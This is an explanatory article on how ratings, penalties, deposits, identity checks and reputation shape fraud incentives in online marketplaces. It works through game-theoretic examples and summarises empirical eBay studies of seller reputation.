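# Incentive design for online marketplaces: how rewards and penalties discourage fraud by buyers and sellers

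## The trust problem in a single sale

Incentive design for online marketplaces is the study of rules that make honest trade pay better than fraud. Sites such as eBay, Taobao and Airbnb bring together strangers who often live far apart and may never deal with each other again. A seller can take the money and send nothing, and a buyer can receive the goods and deny it. Courts rarely help, because a lawsuit over a small parcel costs more than the parcel is worth. Marketplaces therefore rely on ratings, payments that a third party holds until delivery, refunds, deposits, arbitration and the threat of expulsion. Economists analyse these devices with game theory, which models how people choose when each person's result depends on what the others do, and with mechanism design, which starts from a desired outcome and looks for rules that would produce it.

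A single sale shows most of the difficulty. A buyer values an item at $25 and finds it online for $15. Sending it costs the seller $5, and he has no other use for it. If the sale goes through, she gains $10 and he gains $10, so the trade creates $20 of value. We assume for now that both are risk neutral, meaning they care only about the average amount of money they can expect.

### Why a selfish seller keeps the money

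On most sites the buyer pays first. If she doesn't buy, neither party gains anything. If she pays and the seller sends the item, each gains $10. If she pays and he sends nothing, he gains $15 and she loses $15.

We can predict what selfish people would do here by starting at the last decision and reasoning backwards. Once the seller has the $15, sending the item leaves him with $10 and keeping it leaves him with $15, so he keeps it. The buyer can work this out before she pays. She would lose $15 by paying and nothing by staying away, so she stays away. They miss out on the $20 gain even though both of them wanted the trade.

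A different price would not change the seller's mind. At any price he saves exactly $5 by cheating, because the payment is in his hands either way. (Repeated sales do change the sum, since a cheat then risks his later profits.)

Promises and threats don't help much either. Suppose the buyer announces that if nothing arrives, she will spend $40 on a legal claim to recover her $15. If the seller believes her, he ships, and neither could do better by changing plans alone. But the threat is empty, because once he has cheated, the claim would cost her more than she could recover. Game theorists rule out such plans by requiring a subgame perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which nobody gains by departing at any point in the game, including points the players never expect to reach. In the one-off sale between selfish strangers, the only subgame perfect equilibrium is no trade.

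Real buyers do take the risk, partly because many sellers are honest even when cheating is more profitable. Let *h* be the share of honest sellers. The buyer gains $10 with probability *h* and loses $15 with probability 1 − *h*, so she buys if 10*h* − 15(1 − *h*) > 0, which means she must think more than 60% of sellers are honest. This threshold is the price divided by the item's value to her, 15/25, so a lower price reduces it. At $10, the threshold is 40%. No honest seller will ship for less than his $5 cost, and at that price the threshold is still 20%, so no price works if the honest share is below that.

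### Hidden actions and hidden types

This sale has two separate problems, which Myerson (2007), in his Nobel lecture *Perspectives on Mechanism Design in Economic Theory*, distinguished by what is hidden. Moral hazard concerns hidden actions. The seller decides whether to ship after the buyer has committed her money, and she can neither watch nor control him. Adverse selection concerns hidden information. The seller knows whether he is honest, and the buyer does not. Adverse selection damages a market by causing bad sellers to crowd out good ones.

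*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives the classic account of the crowding out. "Lemon" is American slang for a bad car. In the model, the quality of used cars is spread evenly from 0 to 2. Owners value a car at its quality, and buyers value the same car at one and a half times its quality, so every car ought to be sold. But buyers can't tell one car from another and will pay only what the average car on offer is worth to them. At a price *p*, only owners who value their cars at less than *p* will sell, so the average quality on offer is *p*/2. Buyers value that average at three quarters of *p*, which is less than the price. This is true at every price, so nobody trades.

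Something similar can happen with dishonest sellers. Suppose that half of 100 sellers are honest and that, unlike in the main example, shipping costs vary, so 25 honest sellers pay $13 to ship and the other 25 pay $9. The buyer will pay at most $12.50, so the $13 sellers leave. Now only 25 of the remaining 75 sellers are honest, and she will pay at most $8.33. The $9 sellers leave too, and only cheats remain. A low price never drives cheats out because they have no shipping costs to cover. Each lost honest sale would have created at least $12 of value.

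Akerlof argued that the cost of dishonesty includes both the money taken from victims and the legitimate business that never happens. He listed some institutions that counteract dishonesty, including guarantees, which move the risk from buyer to seller, and brand names, which let an unhappy customer retaliate by no longer buying. He also warned that such institutions tend to concentrate power, a concern that applies well to a marketplace that sets the rules for millions of sellers.

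### How buyers cheat

Whoever moves last is tempted to cheat. If the seller ships first and trusts the buyer to pay, he risks only his $5 and stands to gain $10, so he will ship if he thinks more than a third of buyers are honest. But a buyer who has the item saves the full $15 by not paying, three times what a seller saves by not shipping. Seller-first trade therefore needs less trust than buyer-first trade, but it gives the trusted person a stronger temptation to cheat.

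Requiring payment in advance prevents non-payment, the simplest form of buyer fraud, but two others remain possible wherever a marketplace offers refunds. A buyer can falsely claim that the parcel never came or that the item was broken. If the marketplace believes her, she gets a $25 item for nothing and the seller loses $5 plus the item. She can also abuse returns by using the item for a week before sending it back, or by returning an older or damaged one in its place. Any rule that protects buyers by taking their word also gives dishonest buyers a way to cheat, so marketplaces have to design buyers' and sellers' incentives together.

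### Rules as mechanisms

Suppose the marketplace adds a rule that the buyer reports after two weeks whether the item arrived, and the seller pays a fine if the buyer says it did not. This is a mechanism in the sense that the economist Leonid Hurwicz introduced in 1960. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences' *Mechanism Design Theory* (2007) describes a mechanism as a system in which participants send messages and a rule, fixed in advance, assigns an outcome to each combination of messages. More loosely, a mechanism is the designer's decisions about who pays, who reports and who is penalized, given that everyone will follow their own interest.

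A mechanism is incentive compatible if honesty is each party's best choice when the others are honest. Hurwicz's original definition was stricter, requiring honesty to be best whatever the others do. That standard is too strict here. If fines depend on the buyer's word and she always complains, the seller is fined whether or not he ships, so he may as well keep the item.

Plans that look reasonable often fail even the weaker test. Myerson gave the example of a mediator who asks both sides what an object is worth to them and, if the buyer's figure is higher, sets the price halfway between the two. The object is worth $0 or $80 to the seller and $20 or $100 to the buyer, with each value equally likely. A seller who values it at $0 gains $30 on average by telling the truth and $45 by claiming $80, so he lies. When both valuations are private, some worthwhile trades will usually fall through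 under any rules that people join voluntarily. This problem doesn't arise with the $25 item, because both sides know the values and only fraud is in question.

The participation condition requires that an honest party expect to gain from joining, after fees, deposits and penalties imposed by mistake. A $12 listing fee would violate this condition on this sale, because the seller's whole profit is $10.

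Budget balance means that the mechanism pays out exactly what it takes in. Giving the seller's fine to the buyer balances the budget, but it also lets the buyer earn money by lying about the parcel. The marketplace can remove that incentive by keeping or destroying the fine, but then the budget no longer balances. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences describes the same problem in schemes for funding public projects such as bridges, where returning surplus money to the participants destroys their incentive to tell the truth and wasting it is inefficient.

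### How large the penalty must be

The detection rate, *d*, is the probability that a cheating seller suffers the penalty. The false-penalty rate, *q*, is the probability that an honest seller suffers it because of a mistake or a false complaint. The penalty, *F*, is everything a punished seller loses, which can include a fine, a confiscated deposit, a refund of the price, or the profit on later sales that a bad record costs him.

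A seller who ships expects 10 − *qF*. A seller who keeps the item expects 15 − *dF*. Shipping is better when

(*d* − *q*) × *F* > 5.

This is the deterrence condition. The $5 on the right is what cheating saves. Honest sellers also have to find the marketplace worth joining, so if *k* is the cost of any capital they must lock up,

*qF* + *k* < 10.

The capital cost is often small. A $25 deposit locked for two weeks costs about ten cents to a seller who could otherwise earn 10% a year on the money. False penalties are usually the bigger item. Here is what happens when the marketplace catches 60% of cheats and lets its error rate grow, leaving capital costs aside:

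| False-penalty rate *q* | *F* must exceed | Cost to an honest seller per sale | Left of his $10 profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $8.33 | $0 | $10.00 |
| 0.05 | $9.09 | $0.45 | $9.55 |
| 0.2 | $12.50 | $2.50 | $7.50 |
| 0.3 | $16.67 | $5.00 | $5.00 |
| 0.4 | $25.00 | $10.00 | $0 |

At a 5% error rate, the system costs honest sellers little. At 40%, the smallest penalty that deters cheats also takes an honest seller's whole profit, so no penalty can deter cheats and still leave him a profit. Together, the two conditions require *q* to stay below two thirds of *d* in this sale. The limit is tighter for sellers with thin margins. At a price of $7, an honest seller makes only $2, and with *d* still at 0.6 he drops out once *q* passes about 0.17.

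The same arithmetic applies outside online trade. Myerson considered a manager who can gain $30 by abusing a project. The project fails 75% of the time if he abuses it and 50% of the time if he doesn't. Failure is the only evidence of abuse, so *d* is 0.75, *q* is 0.5 and the gap is 0.25. The manager therefore needs a $120 stake in the project's success to offset the $30 gain from abuse, and some of that stake has to be his own money for his backers to profit.

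Polinsky and Shavell (2008), in *law, public enforcement of*, reach the same condition for law enforcement in general. They stress that letting off the guilty and convicting the innocent both weaken deterrence. Letting off the guilty lowers the expected penalty for cheating, while convicting the innocent leaves people with less to gain from staying innocent, since they may be fined anyway. Mistaken convictions also discourage people from taking up useful activities at all, so it can be worth spending money to reduce errors.

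### Certainty against severity

Catching cheats is expensive, but raising a fine costs almost nothing. Becker (1968) therefore argued in *Crime and Punishment* that society could get the same deterrence with fewer police by lowering the probability of punishment and raising its size in proportion. This holds if offenders are risk neutral, because they then respond only to the probability multiplied by the size. A marketplace that made no mistakes could deter the $5 fraud by catching 60% of cheats and fining them a little over $8.33, or by catching 0.6% and fining them a little over $833.

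Becker saw limits to this. Judges and juries may refuse to convict when the punishment is very harsh, and whoever has to approve an $833 fine over a $15 parcel would presumably hesitate too. People who like risk respond more to a rise in the chance of punishment than to an equal percentage rise in its size, and the reverse is true of people who dislike risk. Becker cited estimates for seven serious crimes across American states in which the chance of conviction usually had the larger effect, which in his framework implies that the offenders liked risk. It is unclear whether online fraudsters resemble them. Polinsky and Shavell also object that a rare, enormous fine burdens people who dislike risk simply by exposing them to it.

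Mistaken penalties also impose a limit, and how strict it is depends on what causes the mistakes. Suppose they come from the marketplace's own investigations, so that investigating a tenth as often cuts the chance of penalizing a fraudulent seller from 0.6 to 0.06 and an honest one from 0.05 to 0.005. The penalty must then exceed $90.91 to deter fraud, but the honest seller still loses only about $0.45 a sale on average. Larger penalties can therefore still make up for fewer investigations, as Becker argued, at least for sellers who can bear an occasional large loss.

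Suppose instead that the mistakes come from buyers' false complaints, which don't become rarer when the marketplace cuts staff. Detection falls to 0.06, but *q* stays at 0.05. The fine must then exceed $500 to deter cheating, so an honest seller expects to lose at least $25 in fines on a sale that earns him $10. With *q* at 0.05, once detection drops below 0.075, any fine large enough to deter cheats also drives out honest sellers. Larger fines can make up for weaker detection only while *d* stays far enough above *q*.

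## Reputation: future sales as the reward for honesty

In the one-off sale, the seller keeps the $15 because nothing he does now affects what he earns later. Suppose instead that he will offer the same item again next month to a different buyer, who can see whether the first parcel arrived. He is selfish, but some other sellers are honest. As before, each buyer pays only if she thinks she has more than a 60% chance of getting the item.

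The selfish seller cheats in the second month because no sale follows. In the first month, he makes $15 if he keeps the money and sends nothing, but the next buyer sees his record and stays away. If he ships, he makes $10, and next month he can take $15 and send nothing. Let δ, the discount factor, be the value to him today of a dollar next month. Shipping is worth more to him if 10 + 15δ > 15, so he ships in the first month if δ is above one third, meaning he values next month's dollar at more than about 33 cents today.

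This assumes that the second buyer trusts a clean record, which is reasonable if more than 60% of sellers are honest initially. Suppose only half are. If every selfish seller shipped in the first month, the second buyer would learn nothing from a clean record. She would refuse to buy, and the selfish sellers would have shipped for no reward. If none of them shipped, a clean record would prove honesty, so each of them would gain by shipping. In equilibrium, two thirds of the selfish sellers ship and one third cheat. Five in six first-month buyers then receive the item, and exactly 60% of sellers with clean records are honest, so the second buyer is just willing to pay.

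The minimum share of sellers who must be honest for trade to start falls from 60% to 36%, and each further month of sales multiplies it by 0.6 again. With five months of sales ahead, trade can start when only 8% of sellers are honest.

### A margin worth protecting

Reputation can deter cheating even among sellers who care only about money, if the price is high enough. Klein and Leffler (1981) modeled such sellers in *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, assuming that no court enforces promises and that customers share everything they learn, so a firm that cheats one of them loses them all. Even then, reputation fails if competition pushes the price down to cost, because an honest firm earns nothing on its future sales and so loses nothing by giving them up. The price has to stay far enough above cost that the future margin is worth more than the one-time gain from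 cheating. Klein and Leffler compared this extra to "protection money" that customers pay.

Shapiro (1980), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, a working paper that he published under a slightly different title in 1983, worked out how large the extra must be. Let *p* be the price and *r* the interest rate over the time between one sale and the next. A seller who always ships earns *p* − 5 now and at every later sale, which is worth (*p* − 5)(1 + *r*)/*r* altogether. A cheat earns *p* once and never sells again. Honesty pays if

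*p* ≥ 5 + 5*r*.

In general, the price must cover the cost of honest service plus *r* times the amount cheating would save. With monthly sales and interest of 1% a month, a price of $5.05 is enough, far below the $15 charged.

The premium is this small only because every buyer detects cheating immediately. In Shapiro's model, if buyers take *n* periods to notice, the premium grows roughly *n*-fold. If they detect cheating only some of the time, *r* must be divided by the detection rate, so if they detect a fault one time in a hundred, the $5 item must sell for $10.

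A dishonest seller may also take far more orders than usual before buyers learn of the fraud. At 5% interest per period, Klein and Leffler's condition is that these extra sales stay below 20 times his honest volume. Beyond that, no price keeps him honest, because a higher price also raises the profit on each fraudulent sale. The limit is lower if the price is fixed at $15. Honest trade at one sale per period is then worth $210 to the seller, so he gains more by cheating if he can collect more than 14 payments at once.

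These margins look like easy profits, which attract competitors, but the price can't fall because buyers would rightly distrust a seller who charged less. In Shapiro's model, the profits repay the cost of getting started. A newcomer can charge only what the worst thing a seller could send is worth, which in this sale is nothing. He therefore gives his first item away, loses $5, and earns it back with ordinary interest through the premium on later sales. In Klein and Leffler's model, firms spend the profits on things with no resale value, such as a logo, an expensive sign or advertising. Even a customer who doesn't know a firm's costs can see that it has spent money on its name and would lose that money by cheating.

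Shapiro also showed that a minimum quality standard reduces the premium by reducing what a cheat can save. Suppose the marketplace required tracked parcels, and a cheat had to spend $2 to post an empty box. He would save $3 instead of $5, and the premium would fall from 5*r* to 3*r*.

### Ratings when things go wrong by accident

If an honest seller's parcel is lost in the post, the buyer can't tell the loss from fraud. In *Efficiency and Robustness of Binary Feedback Mechanisms in Trading Environments*, Dellarocas (2003) models this problem with eBay's ratings in mind.

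One seller offers one item per period, indefinitely, to buyers who each appear only once. The buyers bid in an auction, and the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. After being paid, the seller chooses whether to make an effort, which costs him *c*. A good outcome is worth *w* to the second-highest bidder, and a bad one is worth nothing to anybody. The winner then leaves a positive or a negative rating. A bad outcome happens with probability *q* if the seller made the effort and with the larger probability *d* if he didn't. A negative rating is the only punishment here, so *q* is again the false-penalty rate and *d* the detection rate.

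The site shows future buyers one number, the count of negatives among the seller's *N* most recent ratings. (Strictly, each new rating replaces one of the *N* at random, which stops the seller from exploiting his private knowledge of when an old complaint is about to drop off.)

Effort costs the seller *c* and lowers his chance of a negative rating by *d* − *q*. He will make it only if each negative costs him at least *c*/(*d* − *q*) in later income, which is the deterrence condition again, with lower bids as the penalty *F*. But buyers bid less only if they expect worse service from a seller with a worse record, and in equilibrium they have to be right. So the seller does serve them worse. With no negatives he always makes the effort. Each negative then lowers the probability of effort by

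(1 − δ + δ/*N*) × *c* / [δ*w*(*d* − *q*)²].

The seller is less honest when his record is bad, which gives him a reason to be honest while it is good. At every stage, each negative review costs him just enough to leave him indifferent between making an effort and not making one, so he is willing to choose between them at random.

The scheme works only if

*w*/*c* > [δ + *N*(1 − δ)] / [δ(*d* − *q*)²].

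For a patient seller, the right-hand side is close to 1/(*d* − *q*)². The gap *d* − *q* is squared because noise has two effects. It weakens the link between effort and ratings, so each negative rating has to cost the seller more. It also weakens the link between effort and what buyers receive, so buyers lower their bids by less when they learn that a seller has become less careful. If *w*/*c* is below *d*/(*d* − *q*)², the seller never makes an effort, whatever the site publishes.

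Dellarocas illustrated the equilibrium with a discount factor of 0.999 and 30 displayed ratings. A bad outcome has a 10% chance if the seller makes an effort and is certain otherwise. A good item is worth 1.5 times the cost of effort to the second-highest bidder, for example $7.50 if effort costs $5. This ratio exceeds the threshold of about 1.27, so the scheme works, and each negative rating lowers the chance that the seller makes an effort by about 2.8 percentage points.

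| Negatives among 30 ratings | Chance of effort | Price the seller gets |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | $6.75 |
| 5 | 86% | $5.80 |
| 10 | 72% | $4.84 |
| 20 | 43% | $2.94 |
| 30 | 15% | $1.03 |

No seller stays in the top row for long, because one in ten honest sales goes wrong. The formulas imply that in the long run the seller has 12 or 13 visible negative ratings and makes the effort in about 64% of his sales, which is the best that ratings can achieve with these numbers.

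If the seller could commit to making the effort every time, he would earn $1.75 a sale. Under the rating system, starting with a clean record, he earns the equivalent of $1.19. The difference is *qc*/(*d* − *q*), or 56 cents, about a third of his best possible profit. It equals what an honest seller would lose to false penalties under the smallest fine that deters cheating. Buyers have to bid less after a negative rating even if they suspect it was bad luck, because otherwise the seller could profit by cheating and blaming bad luck.

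The 56-cent loss matters less when the margin is larger. If the second-highest bidder values the item at $15, the price in the worked example, the loss comes out of a possible profit of $8.50. Dellarocas also thought that real auctions were less noisy. He guessed that about 1% of honest sales on eBay go wrong, which puts the threshold at 1.04, and he calculated that sellers there keep more than 95% of their best possible profit once *w* exceeds 1.22 times *c*. Fewer than 1% of eBay ratings were neutral or negative, close to what his model predicts, and he took this as a sign that the system worked. Later field studies found that the rate was also low because many unhappy buyers leave no feedback.

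### Why one rating does as well as thirty

The number of ratings, *N*, does not appear in the formula for the loss. If the threshold is met, a site that shows only a seller's latest rating does as well as one that shows the last thirty. The total cost of a negative rating deters cheating, whether that cost falls on one sale or on many. In the illustration, with thirty ratings displayed, a negative lowers the price by about 19 cents a sale and stays on the record for thirty sales on average. With one rating displayed, it lowers the price of the next sale from $6.75 to $1.19. The seller loses about $5.56 in both cases.

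Dellarocas also proved that publishing every rating the seller has ever received would not help. A long record ought to show whether a seller is failing 10% of the time or 100% of the time, but the seller can also see when his record is good enough to let him cheat. If buyers forgave anyone with fewer than, say, 12% negative ratings, he could safely cheat until he got close to that figure.

The result depends on strong assumptions, most importantly that buyers know the seller's costs and odds of failure, so ratings serve only to punish him. In the two-month sale, the record helped buyers work out who was honest. Where sellers differ in honesty or skill, a single rating is weak evidence of either, and a longer record should be useful. Dellarocas left that case open. He also assumed a single seller, though he conjectured that competition would change little, and he selected the best of several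 equilibria. In another, the seller never makes an effort and buyers don't expect him to.

Dellarocas also assumed that buyers rate truthfully, and checked what happens when some give the wrong rating by mistake. If 5% of buyers click the wrong button, an honest seller's chance of a negative rating rises from 10% to 14%, and a cheating seller's falls from 100% to 95%. The loss in the illustration grows from 56 cents to 86 cents, which is about half of the seller's best possible profit.

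About half of eBay sales at the time received no rating, and eBay ignored this silence. Dellarocas compared that policy with counting silence as a positive and counting it as a negative, and found that positive is best. If half of all buyers stay silent, whether satisfied or not, counting silence as positive halves the chance of a negative for honest sellers and cheats alike. Each negative must then cost twice as much to deter cheating, but an honest seller receives half as many, so his expected loss stays at 56 cents. Counting silence as negative punishes him for every satisfied buyer who doesn't rate, which in the $15 sale would cost him $6.11 out of his $8.50. Ignoring silence works as well as counting it as positive if satisfied and dissatisfied buyers are equally likely to rate, and works less well if they aren't.

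Silence still raises the threshold. In the $15 sale, the equilibrium holds only if at least 42% of disappointed buyers leave a rating. The result also assumes that the share of silent buyers is fixed. A seller who can pressure unhappy customers into keeping quiet, or pick customers who never complain, would do very well under a system that counts silence in the seller's favour.

### Starting again under a new name

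Klein and Leffler assumed that a firm caught cheating could not come back under another name. Online, a seller can often do so with just a new email address. Economists call this whitewashing, and in Dellarocas's model it defeats the reputation system if new sellers start with a clean record. A seller would open a new account after his first negative rating, so the rating would not hurt him. He would therefore never make an effort, and buyers would expect this.

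Dellarocas's remedy is to start everyone with the worst possible record, so that a new name is never better than the old one. Honest newcomers lose money as a result, and the amount depends on how many ratings the site shows. In the $15 sale with one rating shown, a newcomer's first item sells for $7.94 instead of $13.50. The $5.56 loss is slightly more than the $5 a cheat saves by not shipping. With thirty ratings shown, his first item sells for a similar $7.78, but his price then recovers slowly, and he loses $167 in total. So when names are free, showing a single rating is strictly better than showing more, and Dellarocas proved that no way of publishing past ratings would cost newcomers less.

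*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) examines whether traders could avoid charging newcomers by adopting a better convention. It models a large population in which people meet in random pairs and each either cooperates or cheats. If both cooperate, each earns 1, and if both cheat, neither earns anything. If only one cheats, the cheat earns 2 and the other loses 1. In every period, some players leave and the same number of newcomers arrive.

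If names are permanent, users can deter cheating by cheating anyone who misbehaved in the previous period and cooperating with everyone else. This fails when new names are free, because a cheater can return as a newcomer and others will cooperate with them. Users could still deter cheating in principle, without treating newcomers differently, if everyone stopped cooperating permanently as soon as anyone cheated. But in a large population someone is always making a mistake, and a single mistake would end all cooperation.

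In the convention that survives occasional mistakes, newcomers pay dues by cooperating with established players, who cheat them about half the time. Being cheated lowers a newcomer's payoff from 1 to -1, so he loses 1 on average in each such meeting. An established player would gain the same amount by cheating a partner, so cheating and starting afresh is no longer profitable. Established players receive about half of the dues, and the rest is wasted. Over a whole career, the waste is about half the value of one cooperative meeting. Friedman and Resnick proved that no equilibrium does noticeably better when the population is large and mistakes are rare.

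Losing half a meeting per career matters little to someone who trades for years, but it matters a lot to a person with one thing to sell, who can expect to gain nothing from a first meeting with an established player.

An entry fee for each new name is a more direct way to collect dues, and in principle it wastes no value if the site shares the money among its members. In the $15 sale, with newcomers and veterans treated alike, the fee must exceed $5 for every order a cheat can take before his ratings expose him. If he can take two, the fee must exceed $10, which is the entire profit of an honest person selling one item. Sharing the money doesn't help people who leave early, and it gives others a reason to stay after they have lost interest. Friedman and Resnick noted that a fee large enough to deter the rich from cheating may shut out the poor.

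They preferred identifiers that each person can obtain only once for a given site. An intermediary checks who the applicant is, confirms that he hasn't had one before, and certifies a pseudonym without seeing it. They compared this to signing the outside of a sealed envelope that holds a letter and a sheet of carbon paper. The signature comes through onto the letter, which the signer never reads. The site's members know that the pseudonym is the only one its holder can have there, and nobody can connect it to a real name. Anyone may still trade without such an identifier, but others will treat him as a probable cheat. Honest newcomers pay no dues, but they must prove their identity to the intermediary, and a determined cheat could still borrow other people's identities.

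*Building trust in online auction markets through an economic incentive mechanism* (Ba, Whinston and Zhang, 2002) adds fines to the identity check. A trusted third party verifies each trader and issues a digital certificate for a one-off fee. Before a trade, each side checks that the other's certificate is valid. A trader who has been cheated can complain, at a small cost, and the third party investigates, awards compensation and fines the cheat. It can't force the cheat to pay, but it can revoke his certificate, and after that nobody will deal with him honestly.

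In one example, an honest trade earns 10 on average, cheating earns 30, and the discount factor is 0.9. The fine on an average trade must be at least 20, the extra gain from cheating, and below 45. Fines rise in proportion to the size of the trade, and the largest trades are twice the average, so a fine of 45 on an average trade means 90 on the largest. The certificate's future value is also 90, and a cheat would give it up rather than pay a bigger fine. Traders will pay up to 100 for the certificate, the value to them of a lifetime of honest trading. Someone who expects to make only one average trade won't pay more than 10.

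Ba and colleagues assumed that the third party never makes a mistake. If it caught 95% of cheats and wrongly fined honest traders in 5% of trades, the smallest fine that deters cheating would rise from 20 to about 22, and an honest trader would lose, on average, about 1.1 of the 10 he earns on each trade.

### Sellers who are about to leave

A permanent name does not restrain a seller who has no more use for it. In the two-month sale, the selfish seller always cheats in the second month, and would do so even if he could not change his name.

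Klein and Leffler described how the incentive to cheat on a firm's last sale can spread to earlier ones. Suppose customers and the firm both know the date of the last sale. The firm will cheat then, however high the price, so customers won't pay for quality on that date. At the sale before it, the firm then has no future sales to protect, so it would cheat there too, and the same reasoning applies back to the first sale. The reasoning fails if nobody knows the date. Customers then accept that some of the firms they deal with are on their last sale, and buying can still be worth the risk.

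This suggests a rough test for the $15 sale. Suppose a selfish seller expects to make one sale a month until some unforeseen event ends his business. Ignoring interest, he gains by shipping if he thinks he has more than a one-in-three chance of still trading next month. Most sellers easily meet this condition. But a seller usually knows he is leaving before his buyers do, and once he has decided to close his account, his chance of trading next month is zero.

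If accounts could be sold, a seller about to leave the market would still have a reason to protect his record, since a name with a good record sells for more. Friedman and Resnick mention a model in which the chance to sell a name privately keeps departing traders honest. But buyers then cannot be sure that the person behind a good record is the one who earned it.

The sellers whom buyers trust most can do the most damage by cheating just before they leave the marketplace. A seller with ten thousand positive ratings has as much reason to cheat on his last day as a seller with ten, and he can collect far more payments before anyone notices. A bond that the marketplace already holds can still deter him, but only if it is larger than what he saves by leaving those orders unfilled.

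## Measured effects of ratings and seller badges

If reputation works as it does in these models, a seller with a long, clean record should sell more often or at higher prices than a newcomer, and a bad rating should reduce his sales or prices. Economists could check this on eBay because its ratings and prices were public. Around 2000, each listing showed the seller's score, which was the number of people who had rated him positively minus the number who had rated him negatively.

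### What a good record is worth

One way to measure the effect of ratings is to compare many sales of the same product and see whether sellers with higher scores get higher prices. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reviewed fifteen earlier studies, nearly all of this kind, with conflicting results. In a study of golf clubs, sellers with more than 675 positive ratings earned about $46 more than newcomers, over 10% of the average price. Three other studies found no effect of good ratings. In a study of collectible coins, a third negative rating cut the price by 11%, but in a study of dolls, sellers with more negative ratings attracted more bidders.

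Such comparisons can overstate or understate the value of a rating. A seller with hundreds of ratings has also had time to learn how to photograph his goods, answer questions quickly and spell titles correctly so that searches find them, and he may have better goods. Attributing the whole difference in results to his rating overstates its value. On the other hand, many auctions end without a sale, and a newcomer's lot sells mainly when it attracts an unusually keen bidder. A study that looks only at completed sales therefore makes newcomers seem to do better than they do, which understates the value of a rating. Adjusting for the number of bidders also understates it, because attracting bidders is one of the ways a good reputation raises the price.

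Resnick and colleagues avoided most of these problems by having one person sell under several names. John Swanson, a co-author, dealt in vintage postcards on eBay and had a feedback score above 2,000 with a single negative rating. He opened seven new accounts and matched 200 pairs of lots by subject and value. One lot in each pair was randomly assigned to his own name and the other to a new one. The two sales were two weeks apart, with the same starting price, shipping terms and service. Each account had its own page design so that buyers would not notice the connection.

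Two pairs were unusable because of a pricing mistake. In the other 198, the established account sold 63% of its lots and the new accounts sold 56%. The established account did better in 81 pairs and a new account did better in 58. The rest were ties, mostly because neither lot sold. The researchers estimated that buyers would pay 8.1% more to the established account, or a little over a dollar on a typical $15 lot. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from about 1% less to about 18% more. Treating lots that sold at the minimum bid differently raises the estimate to nearly 20%.

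An 8.1% premium for established sellers can deter the occasional fraud, but not a large one just before a seller changes his name. If an established seller gets $15 for the item in the worked example, a newcomer would get about $13.88. A seller who cheats once and opens a new account saves $5, then loses about $1.12 on each sale until he has rebuilt his record. He comes out ahead only if he can rebuild it within four sales, which looks unlikely because the new accounts in the experiment collected up to 17 positive ratings without any measurable gain. But if rebuilding takes 100 sales, he loses about $112, which is less than the $115 he saves by cheating 23 customers at once.

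Some of the 8.1% may come from bidders' own good experience with Swanson rather than from his public score. People who had previously left feedback for him accounted for 24% of the bidding on his established account and 11% on the new ones. The experiment also covered only one dealer and one kind of product.

### What a bad rating costs

Resnick and colleagues then tested the effect of complaints. Using fictitious buyers, they bought lots from three of their own new accounts and left one or two negative ratings on each, saying that the goods were not as described. Swanson then sold another 35 matched pairs, with one lot in each pair listed under an account with negative ratings and the other under a clean account. The clean accounts sold 16 lots and the negatively rated ones 14. Buyers paid more to the negatively rated account in 11 pairs and more to the clean one in 9. With so few sales,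 the experiment could have missed a modest effect, but the results showed no sign of one.

Earlier complaints against eBay sellers predicted later ones, but buyers seemed to pay them little attention. On one day in February 1999, sellers with 5 to 20 positive ratings and no earlier complaint received a neutral or negative rating in 0.71% of sales, compared with 2.5% for similar sellers with exactly one earlier complaint. The researchers' main guess was that buyers missed the complaints because few clicked through to the detailed record, and the score on the listing page barely differed between the accounts. In 2003, eBay began to show the percentage of positive ratings beside the score, and an early version of the next study found that this percentage affected prices only after the change.

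Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed individual eBay sellers over time. Comparing each seller with his own past rules out fixed differences between sellers as an explanation for the results. eBay did not publish sales, so they used the flow of ratings as a stand-in. The typical seller's sales grew by 5% a week before his first negative rating and shrank by 8% a week afterwards. At those rates, a seller starting with 100 sales a week would have 163 after ten weeks in the first case and 43 in the second.

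The comparison can't rule out other causes, since a seller who falls ill or takes on too many orders may lose customers and get a complaint for the same reason. Still, the drop is far larger than an 8% difference in price would suggest, so a bad record may hurt a seller mainly through lost sales rather than lower prices.

Later negative ratings did much less damage than the first and arrived 25% faster. The faster arrival fits Dellarocas's model, in which sellers make less effort once their record is worse. The smaller damage fits less well, because in that model each negative rating harms the seller about equally. It makes more sense if buyers use ratings to judge what kind of seller they face and learn most from the first complaint.

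Cabral and Hortacsu also found that sellers with worse reputations were more likely to leave, and that sellers received more negatives than their lifetime average just before leaving. Some may have stopped trying because they had already decided to leave, as the theory of last sales predicts. Others may have left because a run of complaints had ruined their business.

### Whether good ratings mean honest sellers

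A price premium shows what buyers believe about a seller. To test whether those beliefs were correct, Jin and Kato bought baseball cards for their study *Price, Quality and Reputation* (2005). A card's value depends heavily on small flaws in its corners, edges and surface. For up to $20, a professional company will grade a card from 1 to 10 and seal it in plastic. Buyers of an ungraded card online have only the seller's description and a scanned picture to judge it by.

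In 1,124 eBay auctions of five well-known trading cards over seven months in 2001, buyers paid 33% more for ungraded cards that sellers described as a 9, and 51% more for those described as a 10, than for cards with lower claims. The high claims were hard to believe, because a seller who was confident in his card would have paid to have it graded. In May 2001, a Ken Griffey Jr. card with a professional grade of 10 sold for about $1,450, while ungraded copies that sellers called a 10 sold for about $94.

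Jin and Kato then bought 107 ungraded cards, about half from sellers making the boldest claims that week and half from sellers making moderate ones, and sent them for grading. Among the genuine cards that arrived in time for the main comparison, the average grade was 7.30 for the bold sellers and 7.37 for the others. Eleven purchases were frauds, nine of them from the bold sellers. Four of the eleven cards never arrived and seven were counterfeit.

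Sellers with higher ratings were less likely to send a fake card or nothing at all, but among genuine cards, ratings did not predict the grade. Buyers can only use ratings to punish problems they notice. Most can tell that a parcel is missing, but few can tell a grade 7 card from an 8 without a magnifying glass. In the terms used for penalties, the detection rate *d* is high for theft and close to zero for a slightly exaggerated description.

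In the market watch, a higher rating made an auction more likely to end in a sale but did not raise the price of the cards that sold. Doubling a seller's score raised the chance of a sale by about 3 percentage points, while describing an ungraded card as one grade better raised it by nearly 5. A seller who cared only about the current auction would therefore gain more from exaggerating a card's grade than from building a reputation. Sellers who made the boldest claims had average scores of around 300, compared with 700 to 2,000 for the rest, which suggests that sellers with more to lose were more careful.

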